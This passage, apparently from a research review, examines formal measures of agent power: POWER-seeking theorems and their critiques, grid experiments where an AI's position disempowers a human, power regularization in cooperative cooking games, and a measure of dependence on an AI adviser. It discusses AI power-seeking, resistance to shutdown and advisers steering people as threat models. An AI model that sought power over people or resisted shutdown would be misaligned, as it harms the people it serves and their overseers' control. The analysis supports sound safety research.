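Adam Shimi, who commented on the post, thought so. If someone plays better in a game where not everyone can win, the others naturally have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem at first, because he expected total POWER to equal the constant whatever the players did. He also valued that the proof used the same notion of POWER as his single-agent results. Shimi then said that on first reading he had missed how the measure keeps everything else fixed, and that he was now a bit more excited about it. The proof is easy given the definition, so the definition is most of the contribution. As Shimi also pointed out, the definition requires the analyst to know what everyone else will do, which may be the hardest thing to find out.

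Daniel Kokotajlo was bothered that total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays, and suggested using each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading because the shares always add up to the same amount, while total POWER varies. For example, if a win in matching pennies scores 1 and a loss scores 0, total POWER is 2 when both players always show heads and 1 when both toss fair coins, but each player's share is a half in both cases. The Banzhaf index has the same drawback.

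A more serious difficulty is that at equilibrium a player's POWER equals its expected reward, as the companion post *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* notes. In Görlach and Motz's cake example, player 1 has zero bargaining power, but with the cake as its only goal, its POWER is 0.9, the share it can expect. POWER measures how well placed an agent is, and we need another comparison to tell how much of that is the agent's own doing.

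The definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who is sure that the other will tear off the steering wheel has to swerve. Turner considers this a form of power but puts it outside the scope of the theory. Similarly, a buyer and a seller might both be willing to accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. If the buyer makes a binding promise not to pay more than $5,000, he has fewer options but gets a better deal.

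The theorem also covers only constant-sum games. Stavrianos suspected that when all the players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as if the others did exactly what it wanted, but this isn't true for every combination of strategies. Suppose two friends each score 2 if they meet at one café, 1 if they meet at another and 0 if they miss each other. If both go to the second café, neither gains by going to the first alone, so each has a POWER of 1. Each would have a POWER of 2 if the other went to the first café.

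In friendlier groups, everyone can have a lot of control at once. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend can therefore get the group to order any pizza. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of another's.

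### An AI that learns against a fixed person

Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents disempower others. The constant-sum theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes opposed interests. Harris ran experiments to see what happens when two agents' goals are merely unrelated.

A person and an AI each occupy one cell of a three-by-three grid and move at the same time. They can share a cell or pass through each other. Each can be in any of the nine cells, so there are 81 joint states. A reward function gives each joint state a random number between 0 and 1, so each agent's reward depends on where both of them are.

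The person learns first. For each goal she might have, the program finds her best policy in a world where the AI moves at random, which represents the time before anyone has built a capable AI. It then freezes her policy and finds the AI's best policy against it. It calculates what each agent would collect from each of the 81 joint states if both followed these policies, and averages the results over many pairs of goals.

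Freezing the person's policy reflects an assumption that AI will learn so much faster than people that their policies will be effectively fixed while the AI learns. It also avoids a technical problem, because if the two agents learned best replies to each other, there might be several Nash equilibria, each with different values of POWER.

The person's score now measures how well she does with her old habits once the AI has adapted to them. It is no longer POWER in Stavrianos's sense, which assumes that she chooses the best reply to the AI. If she could relearn while the AI stayed the same, her score could not fall. Part of her loss in these experiments therefore comes from being unable to adapt.

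When the two always had identical goals, their POWERs necessarily coincided in every joint state, because they received the same reward at the same moment. The person's POWER was higher when she had more options, and also when the AI had more. It was slightly higher with the AI in the centre and herself in the top-left corner (0.9206) than with herself in the centre and the AI in a corner (0.9139). Harris's explanation is that the AI could pursue their shared goal more capably than she could. She had, after all, learned her policy for a world in which the AI moved at random.

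With unrelated goals, the person still did best in the centre, but she now did better when the AI was in a corner and had few options. The AI also did best in the centre, and the person's position hardly affected how well it did. Harris and simonsdsuo suggest that the AI could exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly from anywhere. Across the 81 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5. (A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.) Harris and simonsdsuo call the tendency of agents with unrelated goals to value opposite positions *instrumental misalignment by default*.

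They then varied how often the goals matched. With some probability the two agents had identical goals, and otherwise their goals were unrelated.

| How often the goals are identical | Correlation between goals | Correlation between POWERs |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | about −0.5 |
| about one time in five | about 0.2 | about 0 |
| always | 1 | 1 |

The middle row describes pairs of agents that agree completely one time in five and have nothing in common the other four times. Agents that always agree a little might behave differently, and Harris acknowledges that the shape of the curve depends strongly on this way of mixing goals.

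The correlation is negative because each agent's goal covers both positions, so the AI changes the person's reward whenever it moves, even though the agents can't block or push each other. An AI with more options can steer the pair towards the arrangements it prefers, which are unrelated to the ones the person is aiming for. If each agent had cared only about its own cell, the AI's position could not have affected the person. The result is therefore good evidence of conflict between agents that care about the same features of the world, but it does not show that agents with separate concerns will compete.

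The AI did not set out to restrict the person either. The correlation compares positions, and a position can be good for the AI and bad for her without the AI having taken anything from her to reach it.

Harris concedes several other limits. The AI knows the person's policy perfectly, and the person never considers that the AI might exist, so the model reveals little about agents that are unsure of each other. For example, it can't be used to answer one reader's question about whether two agents with the same goal might each start hoarding resources in case the other failed, and end up fighting over them. It is also a poor model of two roughly equal opponents, such as two chess players, and of a period in which AI learns only somewhat faster than people do. A different choice of initial random behaviour for the AI might have changed the results significantly.

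Correlation is also a crude measure of how well two goals agree. The person's and the AI's rewards could be highly correlated across states even if the AI's favourite state were the person's worst one, and the AI would then head for that state.

The last post in the series uses a larger grid with a more complicated layout and adds a simple physical interaction between the agents. Harris and simonsdsuo conclude from the series that agents whose goals don't conflict still tend to compete over useful positions, at least in the settings they examined.

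### Which goals go into the average?

Every score in these experiments is an average over randomly drawn goals, so it can depend on the distribution the analyst chooses. Turner and colleagues say that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution". For example, if the only goal in the distribution is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

Averaging can mislead in other ways too. A machine that was superhuman at making paperclips and useless at everything else would have little POWER, although few people would call it weak. A state can also have a higher average value than another state that is better for most goals. Suppose one state is worth 1 for a quarter of an agent's possible goals and 0 for the rest, while another is worth 0.2 for all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.25, but the second is worth more for three quarters of the goals. Turner and colleagues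 describe such an environment, where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

They answer the first problem by no longer relying on any one distribution of goals. Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a room with two states, in either of which it can stay, and the three final states have rewards of 3, 1 and 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the room's states gets it in the other four, so the room is the better choice in two thirds of the assignments. The same is true for any three different numbers. In general, if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, then for every distribution of goals, at least as many reshufflings give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

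Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it helps much in predicting how an actual agent will behave. He argues that an agent pursues the goals it has, so goals made by reshuffling its values matter only if it could easily have had them instead. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but he could not easily have ended up with that goal. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three quarters of the reshufflings favour a crime, but this does not make him any more likely to commit one.

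His earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorem describes what would happen if AI designers used no judgement, while we want to know what will happen given the choices they make. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this difficulty needs its own argument. He seems right that the theorem can't supply one, because counting reshufflings doesn't show how training selects among them. Most reshufflings of a practical goal, such as eating the dots in Pac-Man, would also be very odd goals, with rewards scattered over states in no describable pattern.

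Another problem with counting states is that the count depends on how the analyst describes the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 20 states and the room has two, and rewards are random as before, Dreamland has a POWER of 20/21, or about 0.95, compared with 2/3 for the room. If most agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that all 20 states amount to much the same thing, counting states doesn't reliably predict what it would do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second view, which also seems more plausible. It weakens the argument that agents will resist being shut down merely because shutdown is a single state.

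Thorstad also objects that an agent in a good position to reach its goals need not threaten anyone, since it might be trying to benefit humanity or save the whales. He cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The grid experiments are more relevant to this objection than the theorems are, because they measure how an AI's position affects somebody else. But they too use random goals, for both the person and the AI. The correlation of −0.5 therefore applies to unrelated goals, and whether it applies to an AI that people have trained depends on how closely its goals resemble theirs.

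Turner has since added a note to his website's copy of Stavrianos's post, warning that reward in training often acts more like a setting for how much an AI learns from each example than like an incentive. So even if we knew which reward functions designers would use, we might not know which goals their systems would end up with.

### What survives without knowing the goals

Tarsney asks which comparisons of power hold with almost no assumptions about goals. He assumes that an agent's goal treats no outcome as special in advance, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He describes a position by the set of *lotteries* it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose it. If its set extends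 beyond the other's in every direction, as it might with extra money or energy, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Few real choices are like this, since most options close off some possibilities. Tarsney proved that no power ranking covering every pair of positions can always predict which of the two an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/4.

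| Agent | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. However we rearrange the rewards, the easy-to-please agent still prefers the first position and the hard-to-please agent still prefers the second. An analyst who says which position has more POWER is therefore assuming something about how demanding agents tend to be.

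The exception is a position of nearly absolute power, where an agent can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would prefer such a position, so the details of the distribution matter much less. Tarsney expects his positive results to predict more about AI systems that have a good chance of reaching it. They may predict little about systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and pursuing more power is risky.

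Tarsney also points out that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This answers anyone who demands near certainty before taking the risk seriously, but not Thorstad, who asks why a trained system's goals should resemble random ones. Tarsney offers no argument that they do, and accepts that future systems may predictably have goals that make them uninterested in power.

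## Two cooks sharing a pot: how much one agent could harm another

When a team already has a task, it is more useful to measure how much each member depends on the others behaving as expected than to average over the goals its members might have had. Workers on an assembly line can make more than workers who each build the whole product alone, but any one of them can stop the line. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) measures this dependence as the reward one agent would lose if another acted against it for a single step.

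### One hostile step

They call the measure *one-step adversarial power*. Let π stand for everyone's usual policies, and let Qᵢ(s, π) be the total reward that agent i can expect from situation s onwards if everyone follows them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total if agent j takes action a now and everyone, including j, follows π afterwards. Then

power of j over i = Qᵢ(s, π) − min over a of Qᵢ(s, a).

For example, if a cook expects 60 points from the rest of a shift and her partner's most damaging move would reduce that to 40, the partner's power over her is 20 points.

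An agent whose actions are all equally harmful has no power on this measure. If each of j's actions takes 10 points from i, i already expects to lose 10 points, and j can't make the loss any bigger. Although this seems odd, a measure of control should depend on what an agent can change, and j can't avoid hurting i. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) similarly requires an adviser's power to be zero when its messages have no effect.

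The measure also ignores any good that j could do, because it counts only losses relative to what i currently expects. By this measure, a factory owner who already pollutes a river as much as she can has no power over the people downstream, although she could close the factory tomorrow. Basteck and Lojkine's menus would reflect her power, since they include good results as well as bad ones. One-step power is better suited to teams whose members start out cooperating.

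### Paying for protection

In the *Attack-Defense game*, Ruth and Sam each choose X, Y or Z. The table shows Ruth's rewards, and Sam's are the mirror image. The last column assumes that Sam normally plays X or Y.

| Ruth plays | Sam plays X | Sam plays Y | Sam plays Z | Sam's power over Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X earns Ruth 3 if Sam cooperates, but he can reduce that to 0 by playing Z. Y earns her 2 whatever he does. Li and Dennis score an action by taking its reward and subtracting λ times the partner's power, where λ is a weight the designer sets. X scores 3 − 3λ and Y scores 2, so Y scores higher when λ is greater than 1/3.

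We can read the weight as a probability. If Sam tried to harm Ruth with probability λ, X would give her 3 with probability 1 − λ and nothing otherwise, so her expected payoff would again be 3 − 3λ. A weight of 1/3 therefore corresponds to Sam being hostile one time in three.

A larger version of the game offers several degrees of protection. (It also has an attacking action, F, which is never worth playing for its own reward.)

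| Action | Reward if the partner cooperates | Reward if the partner attacks | Partner's power | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Each move down the table lowers the agent's reward by half a point, but the first move reduces the partner's power by 2.5 points and the last by only 0.5. Full protection is worthwhile only for an agent that cares more about the partner's power than about its own reward.

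### Training agents to depend on each other less

In a task with many steps, the penalties add up:

score of i = expected task reward − λ × (sum of the partner's power over i at each step).

With several partners, Li and Dennis use the average of their powers at each step.

The penalty has to apply in every situation, including those the team would reach only after a mistake. If it applied only at the start, the agents might begin by working separately, but after one of them failed, nothing would discourage the others from forming an assembly line with it, so its failure would lead them to depend on it more.

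Each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so it isn't obvious that all of them can follow their best policies at once. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game, but it doesn't apply directly here because the penalty depends on the agents' policies as well as the actions they take. Li and Dennis construct a second game in which, with some probability, an adversary chooses one partner's move. Nash's theorem applies to that game, and they show that its equilibria correspond to equilibria of the original game with the penalty included. They conclude that an equilibrium exists for any weight, although the proof uses λ as the adversary's probability and so seems to cover only weights up to 1. The result doesn't establish whether training will find an equilibrium or whether there is more than one.

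The first training method, Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), implements the second game. At each step while one agent learns, the program has probability λ of replacing its partner's action with a hostile one. The other method, Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM), calculates at every step how much a hostile action would have hurt the agent and subtracts λ times that loss from the agent's reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can be reset to try out the hostile action, but it lets the agent learn that it is vulnerable without waiting for a rare attack. In both methods, a separate adversary learns which single action does the most damage.

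### The shared pot

Li and Dennis tested both methods in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. Each has a private pot, and they share a nearer pot in the middle. A soup needs three onions or three tomatoes and earns the team 20 points. Neither cook can take an ingredient out of a pot.

In 105 steps, the team can make nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot and the other a private one, eight if both use private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line at the shared pot. But the nine-soup plan brings the tomato cook within reach of the shared pot while she is carrying a tomato, so one wrong move from her can spoil the onion cook's soup.

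The table gives averages over five training runs with λ = 0.25, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 ± 0.2 | 217.1 ± 47.9 | 203.8 ± 26.1 |
| SBPR | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 118.4 ± 40.3 | 71.1 ± 13.8 |
| PRIM | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 9.2 | 76.6 ± 18.6 |

PRIM lowered the task reward by 10 per cent, about what one would expect from giving up one soup in nine, but it also cut the power over each cook by about 60 per cent. That drop is large compared with the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance, even with only five runs. The evidence that PRIM is better than SBPR is much weaker, because PRIM had the lower figure for the first cook and SBPR for the second.

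Giving up 10.5 points of reward removed about 130 points of power, so the exchange is worthwhile if the weight on power is above roughly 0.08. Power can exceed the total reward because it is summed over many steps. A soup that a partner could spoil at any of five steps counts five times, even though the partner can spoil it only once.

Power did not fall to zero, presumably because the cooks share their reward. Even a cook who keeps to her own pot can reduce the other's points by wasting a step. Contributing a lot to a team therefore gives an agent power on this measure, because the agent could stop contributing.

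### A 100,000-point accident

In a second kitchen, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing two different ones causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points. Li and Dennis used a much smaller weight here, 0.0001. The averages again come from five runs, except for the version of SBPR with a fixed adversary, which had three.

| Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
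|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| SBPR | 105.0 ± 0.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| SBPR, fixed adversary | 65.5 ± 16.2 | 174 ± 176 | 218 ± 213 |
| PRIM | 94.2 ± 0.0 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 |

Only PRIM avoided very high power without a large loss of reward. The fixed adversary, which always used the action for handling ingredients, also kept power low, but the team lost more than a third of its reward. Ordinary SBPR failed to protect the cooks. With a probability of 0.0001 per step, a hostile action occurs about once in 95 games, so the learning agents rarely encountered one.

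The spreads in the first two rows are huge because either cook may end up using the shared pot, and only that cook is exposed. The SBPR figures almost exactly match a case in which the first cook faced a power of about 370,000 in four runs and none in the fifth, while the second cook faced about 390,000 in the fifth run and none in the others. The second cook's average of 78,370 would then be far from the power that cook faced in any single run.

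### When there are several partners

Averaging over partners can hide concentration in the same way. In another of Li and Dennis's test games, one player divides five coins among several bins. Suppose Ruth is that player and has three partners, including Sam and Tom. A coin in her own bin is worth 1 to her. A coin in a bin she shares with one partner is worth 2 if he accepts and nothing if he rejects, and partners accept 90 per cent of the time.

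If Ruth puts all five coins in the bin she shares with Sam, she can expect 9 points, and Sam can take all 9 away. If she puts three in Sam's bin and two in Tom's, she can still expect 9, but Sam can now take only 5.4 and Tom 3.6. In both cases, the amount a partner can take away, averaged over her three partners, is 3 points. The training objective therefore gives Ruth no reason to avoid depending entirely on Sam.

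Using the largest power instead of the average would separate the two plans, 9 against 5.4. So would the concentration measures in *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026). The *top-k share* is the fraction of the total that the k largest holders have between them. With k = 1, it is 100 per cent when Sam holds everything and 60 per cent when he shares it with Tom. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of the shares, falls from 1 to 0.52. (*Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) applies the same index to voting power.)

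As with shares of voting power, these figures don't show how much anybody could lose. They would be the same whether each partner could make Ruth lose one point or a thousand, so a designer would also need to look at the largest possible loss.

No way of combining measurements of each partner's power alone can detect harm that two partners can only cause together. Suppose Ruth is baking bread worth 10 points, and Sam and Tom each run a fan that clears the gas from her oven. One fan is enough, so neither of them can cause an explosion by stopping alone. If both stop, there is an explosion and Ruth loses 100 points.

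| | Tom's fan on | Tom's fan off |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's fan on | 10 | 10 |
| Sam's fan off | 10 | −90 |

Both fans are normally on. Sam can't hurt Ruth by switching his off, and neither can Tom, so each has a power of zero. The average, the sum and the maximum are all zero too. Together, though, they can cost her 100 points. A group version of the measure finds this by letting every member of a group C deviate at once:

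power of C over i = Qᵢ(s, π) − min over joint actions a of C of Qᵢ(s, a).

Adding up individual powers can also overstate a group's power. If Sam and Tom could each spoil the same 20-point soup, their individual powers would add up to 40, but the pair's power would be only 20.

The group version takes much more computation as the number of partners grows. Nine partners form 511 possible groups, and if each partner has six actions, as the cooks in Overcooked do, all nine together have about ten million joint actions. Checking every pair takes far less computation, since there are 36 pairs with 36 joint actions each, and it would reveal the danger from the fans. Checking only partners who might conspire could miss that danger, because a single power cut could stop both fans without Sam and Tom coordinating.

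Looking only one step ahead can hide danger too. Suppose Sam could turn on the gas now and light a match at the next step. The measure assumes that he returns to his usual policy after one hostile action. If that policy is to turn the gas off again, his power is close to zero. Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work. (The case of the AI adviser considers the worst case over a whole relationship.)

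### Which partners to fear

An unrestricted adversary is a poor training partner for a cooperative task because it can refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that blocked the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. An agent learns little from such a partner if nothing the agent does would help. The paper therefore restricts the adversary to *rational* policies, meaning those that would earn it the highest reward with at least one possible partner.

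Even a rational adversary can do a lot of damage. In one kitchen, a cook earned 240 points alongside a copy of itself, but it had learned to expect its partner to move around it clockwise. An adversary that went anticlockwise cut the reward to 4.6. Going anticlockwise is a sensible way to move, and the cook could have learned to work with it.

Restricting Sam to rational actions reverses the advice in the Attack-Defense game. Playing Z earns him nothing whatever Ruth does, so he would never choose it for his own benefit. Without Z, he has no power over Ruth when she plays X, so she has no reason to settle for Y. But Z is still a danger if Sam might malfunction or have goals the table leaves out. The restriction could therefore remove some of the protection Li and Dennis wanted against failures, attacks and changes in a partner's incentives.

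### Messages and second routes

Partners can also do harm through the messages they send. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (Piazza, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) extended one-step power to include the most damaging message a partner could send. Three predators were trained to find prey while exchanging messages. They always succeeded when they cooperated, but their success rate fell to 84 per cent without messages and to zero when they communicated in a competitive setting. After training with a penalty on power, they succeeded every time in all three conditions.

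In a second task, a similar penalty made an agent wait before acting instead of trusting a message, so each game took about three steps rather than two. Piazza and colleagues also note that messages that are harmless one at a time can be harmful in combination, and that measures of individual agents' power may miss the power of a coalition.

Reducing dependence doesn't always make a team less productive. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, found that 30 per cent of the channels in one trained team carried nearly 70 per cent of its communication. They trained an adversary to do as much damage as possible while cutting few channels, then retrained the team against it. The adversary could cut several channels at once, so it could find combinations that a pairwise measure would miss. The retrained teams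 spread their communication more evenly and resisted attacks better. They also performed better when nobody attacked them, though they communicated slightly more. The original teams had apparently settled into a poor arrangement, unlike the cooks, who had to give up a more productive plan to reduce their dependence.

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on tasks such as traffic control and flying drones. They found that defences against small disturbances to every agent could fail when a single agent suffered a larger one.

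Teams of language models can depend heavily on a single message. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran such teams more than 29,000 times, often deliberately losing, delaying or corrupting a message. Under these faults, flat teams still completed 53 per cent of their tasks, compared with about 3 per cent for teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy. Most of the advantage came when one agent handed evidence to another that checked it or made a decision, mainly because the second agent in a flat team could get the evidence another way. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while changing the model rescued less than 5 per cent.

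An earlier experiment favoured hierarchies. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), hierarchical teams with faulty agents lost 5.5 per cent of their performance, while two other structures lost 10.5 and 23.7 per cent. The type of fault may explain why the experiments differ, since a supervisor can correct a bad answer she sees but can't recover evidence that never reaches her. If so, a second route for information matters more than whether the team has a boss. Zhou and colleagues also found that the evidence could not be recovered when the same fault affected every route, just as Ruth's bread survives if one fan fails but not if both do.

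## A person who relies on an AI adviser

A team can protect itself by getting information through two routes, but a person who takes every question to one trusted adviser has only one. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman measures how much control such a person keeps. He worries that people gradually stop rejecting advice from an AI that can only advise, even though their freedom to ignore it makes it seem safe. For example, a driver finds that a navigation app is usually right and stops checking its directions. A year later, she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has lost the habit of overruling the app.

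### What she can still guarantee

At each step, the driver, whom we'll call Ruth, follows the adviser's recommendation with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have chosen without it. We call ε her *reliance*. The model leaves out the possibility that she learns something from the advice and makes a different plan. For example, she might infer from a recommended detour that there is traffic ahead, and take a third road.

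Ruth's power is the value she can still guarantee for each goal, whatever the adviser says. For a goal u, a situation x and a reliance of ε, it is

W(u, x, ε) = max over Ruth's policies of [min over the adviser's messages of her total discounted reward].

As with alpha power, Ruth's plan has to work against every possible reply. Li and Dennis allowed a partner one hostile step, but here every message from the adviser for the rest of the relationship may be hostile. Her plan can respond to events but not to the messages, so it describes what she does when she is not following advice.

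Oberman instead measures the adviser's power by how far it could move events from Ruth's default course. He compares the probabilities of what she does and where she ends up, with and without the advice, and takes the largest difference the adviser could cause. In a single step, this difference cannot exceed her reliance, ε. If ε is 0.2, no message can change the probability of anything Ruth does next by more than 20 percentage points. Moving her towards harm counts as much as moving her towards good, because the measure is meant to capture a threat.

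### Comparing futures without choosing a goal

Oberman's definition starts from the set of futures a person can bring about. If Ruth can bring about every future that Sam can, and some others, she has at least as much power as he does. She can do at least as well as Sam for any goal, so nobody needs to know what either of them wants. Unlike POWER, the definition doesn't depend on which goals go into an average.

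This comparison leaves many pairs unranked. In Oberman's example, one person is wealthy but housebound and another is poor but mobile, and each can do things the other can't. Ranking them requires a second layer, which uses a further assumption to turn each set of futures into a number. POWER is one such number, and empowerment, a measure from information theory, is another. Any reasonable measure preserves the first layer's rankings, so the measures can disagree only about pairs that the first layer leaves unranked.

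Oberman uses the person's initial goal in his own calculations. This assumes much less than a distribution over all possible goals would, since one can ask people what they want. But the model can't represent an adviser changing what Ruth wants, which Oberman leaves to future work.

### How much reliance can cost

Ruth's guaranteed value never rises as she relies more on the adviser, whatever her goal, provided the adviser can recommend anything she could have done herself. An adviser she follows often can then imitate one she follows rarely by recommending what she was going to do anyway on the extra occasions, so the worst it can do is at least as bad.

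An AI plausibly meets the condition if it can write any text, but a more limited device might not. Suppose a satnav could display only the fastest route, and Ruth could not find that route herself. The more often she followed the satnav, the earlier the arrival time she could guarantee. So restricting what an adviser can recommend is an alternative to restricting how much people rely on it.

Oberman also limits the size of the loss. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, then

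loss of guaranteed value ≤ ε / (1 − γ)².

With a discount factor of 0.9, the most Ruth could collect is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If her reliance is 5 per cent, the limit on her loss is 0.05/(1 − 0.9)² = 5, or half of that maximum. The denominator is squared because the adviser can divert her at every step, and each diversion can spoil everything after it.

How close the loss comes to this limit depends on whether mistakes last. In Oberman's simplest example, Ruth chooses in every round between a hard task that she values at 1 and an easy one that she values at 0. Without the adviser, she would always choose the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, she still does the hard task in a fraction 1 − ε of the rounds, so her guaranteed value per round is exactly 1 − ε. Suppose instead that she earns 1 per round while she keeps her savings, and that following one piece of bad advice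 loses them permanently.

| Case (reliance 5 per cent, discount factor 0.9) | Guaranteed value lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A bad choice affects only its own round | 0.5 |
| A bad choice is permanent | 3.1 |
| General limit | 5 |

The limit stops being informative once Ruth's reliance reaches 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, because the formula then allows her to lose everything. This happens at 10 per cent reliance when γ is 0.9 and at 1 per cent when γ is 0.99. For someone who cares about the distant future, the formula rules out a total loss only if she hardly ever follows the advice.

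### Three parts of the loss

Guaranteed value describes Ruth's position at one moment. Oberman calculates her net loss from the relationship so far by adding two losses and subtracting a credit. An invented case illustrates the calculation.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| What Ruth could have obtained at the start, on her own | 10 |
| What she could obtain on her own from where she is now | 8 |
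| What she can guarantee from here at her current reliance | 5 |
| What she can expect from here, given the advice she really gets | 7 |

The adviser has already steered her into a situation that is worse by 2. She can also no longer guarantee another 3 in value that she could obtain on her own. The adviser's help offsets 2 of this, because the advice she actually gets is better than the worst possible advice. The total is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is also the difference between the 10 she started with and the 7 she can now expect.

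The total loss can hide a person's dependence on an adviser. Suppose Ruth's reliance in the task example is 30 per cent and a kind adviser always recommends the hard task. She does it every round and loses nothing. Her guaranteed value per round has still fallen to 0.7, but the credit cancels the fall, so her total loss is zero, the same as for someone who never asks for advice. Anyone using this accounting to judge dependence should therefore look at the second part on its own.

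### Why count a kind adviser as a loss?

Oberman takes his reason from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, a person is free to the extent that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in her affairs, whether or not anyone does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this with slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. Pettit's view is that they remain unfree because the master could change his mind. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, they would be largely free, and a slave who learned to keep his master in a good mood would become freer. According to another entry in the encyclopedia, domination comes in degrees and doesn't require total power, which fits a reliance between 0 and 1.

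Critics such as Robert Goodin and Matthew Kramer think that non-domination is just security against interference. If so, what matters is how probable bad advice is, and typical control would be the better measure. Pettit replies that an exceptionally benevolent master is still a master, even if he is very unlikely to interfere. The critics' position is somewhat plausible for a human adviser whom Ruth has known for thirty years. It is less plausible for an AI, because a company can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight, and the old model's record of good advice is then weak evidence about the new one.

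Pettit objects only to *arbitrary* power, however, and Oberman's formula has no such restriction. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can thwart her this evening, but he does not dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions. If Andrea's goal is a drink tonight, a worst-case calculation treats Bob as a threat. The calculation would reflect her control over him only if it excluded the actions her instructions forbid. An analyst applying the formula to an AI adviser must likewise decide which rules are reliable enough to justify excluding messages the adviser could otherwise send.

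*Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea to AI more widely. It discusses Sparks and Jayaram, who argue that government by algorithm can reduce domination, while accepting that algorithms could also make it worse.

Another objection is that some dependence is good. Children depend on their parents' discretion, and few people want to abolish families. Defenders of Pettit answer that the relationship as a whole can be valuable even if the arbitrary power in it is not. They point out that children's rights improved family life by reducing that power. They also grant that freedom is one good among several. Ruth may likewise reasonably accept the loss of a guarantee in return for better advice than she could get elsewhere.

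A more serious problem is that the formula holds reliance fixed when calculating the worst case. It assumes that Ruth would keep following ruinous advice at the same rate forever, but a real person might notice after the second mistake and delete the app. The measure therefore probably overstates what she has lost when harms are visible and reversible. It is more accurate when she can't tell good advice from bad, or when the first mistake can't be undone.

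### A check made once

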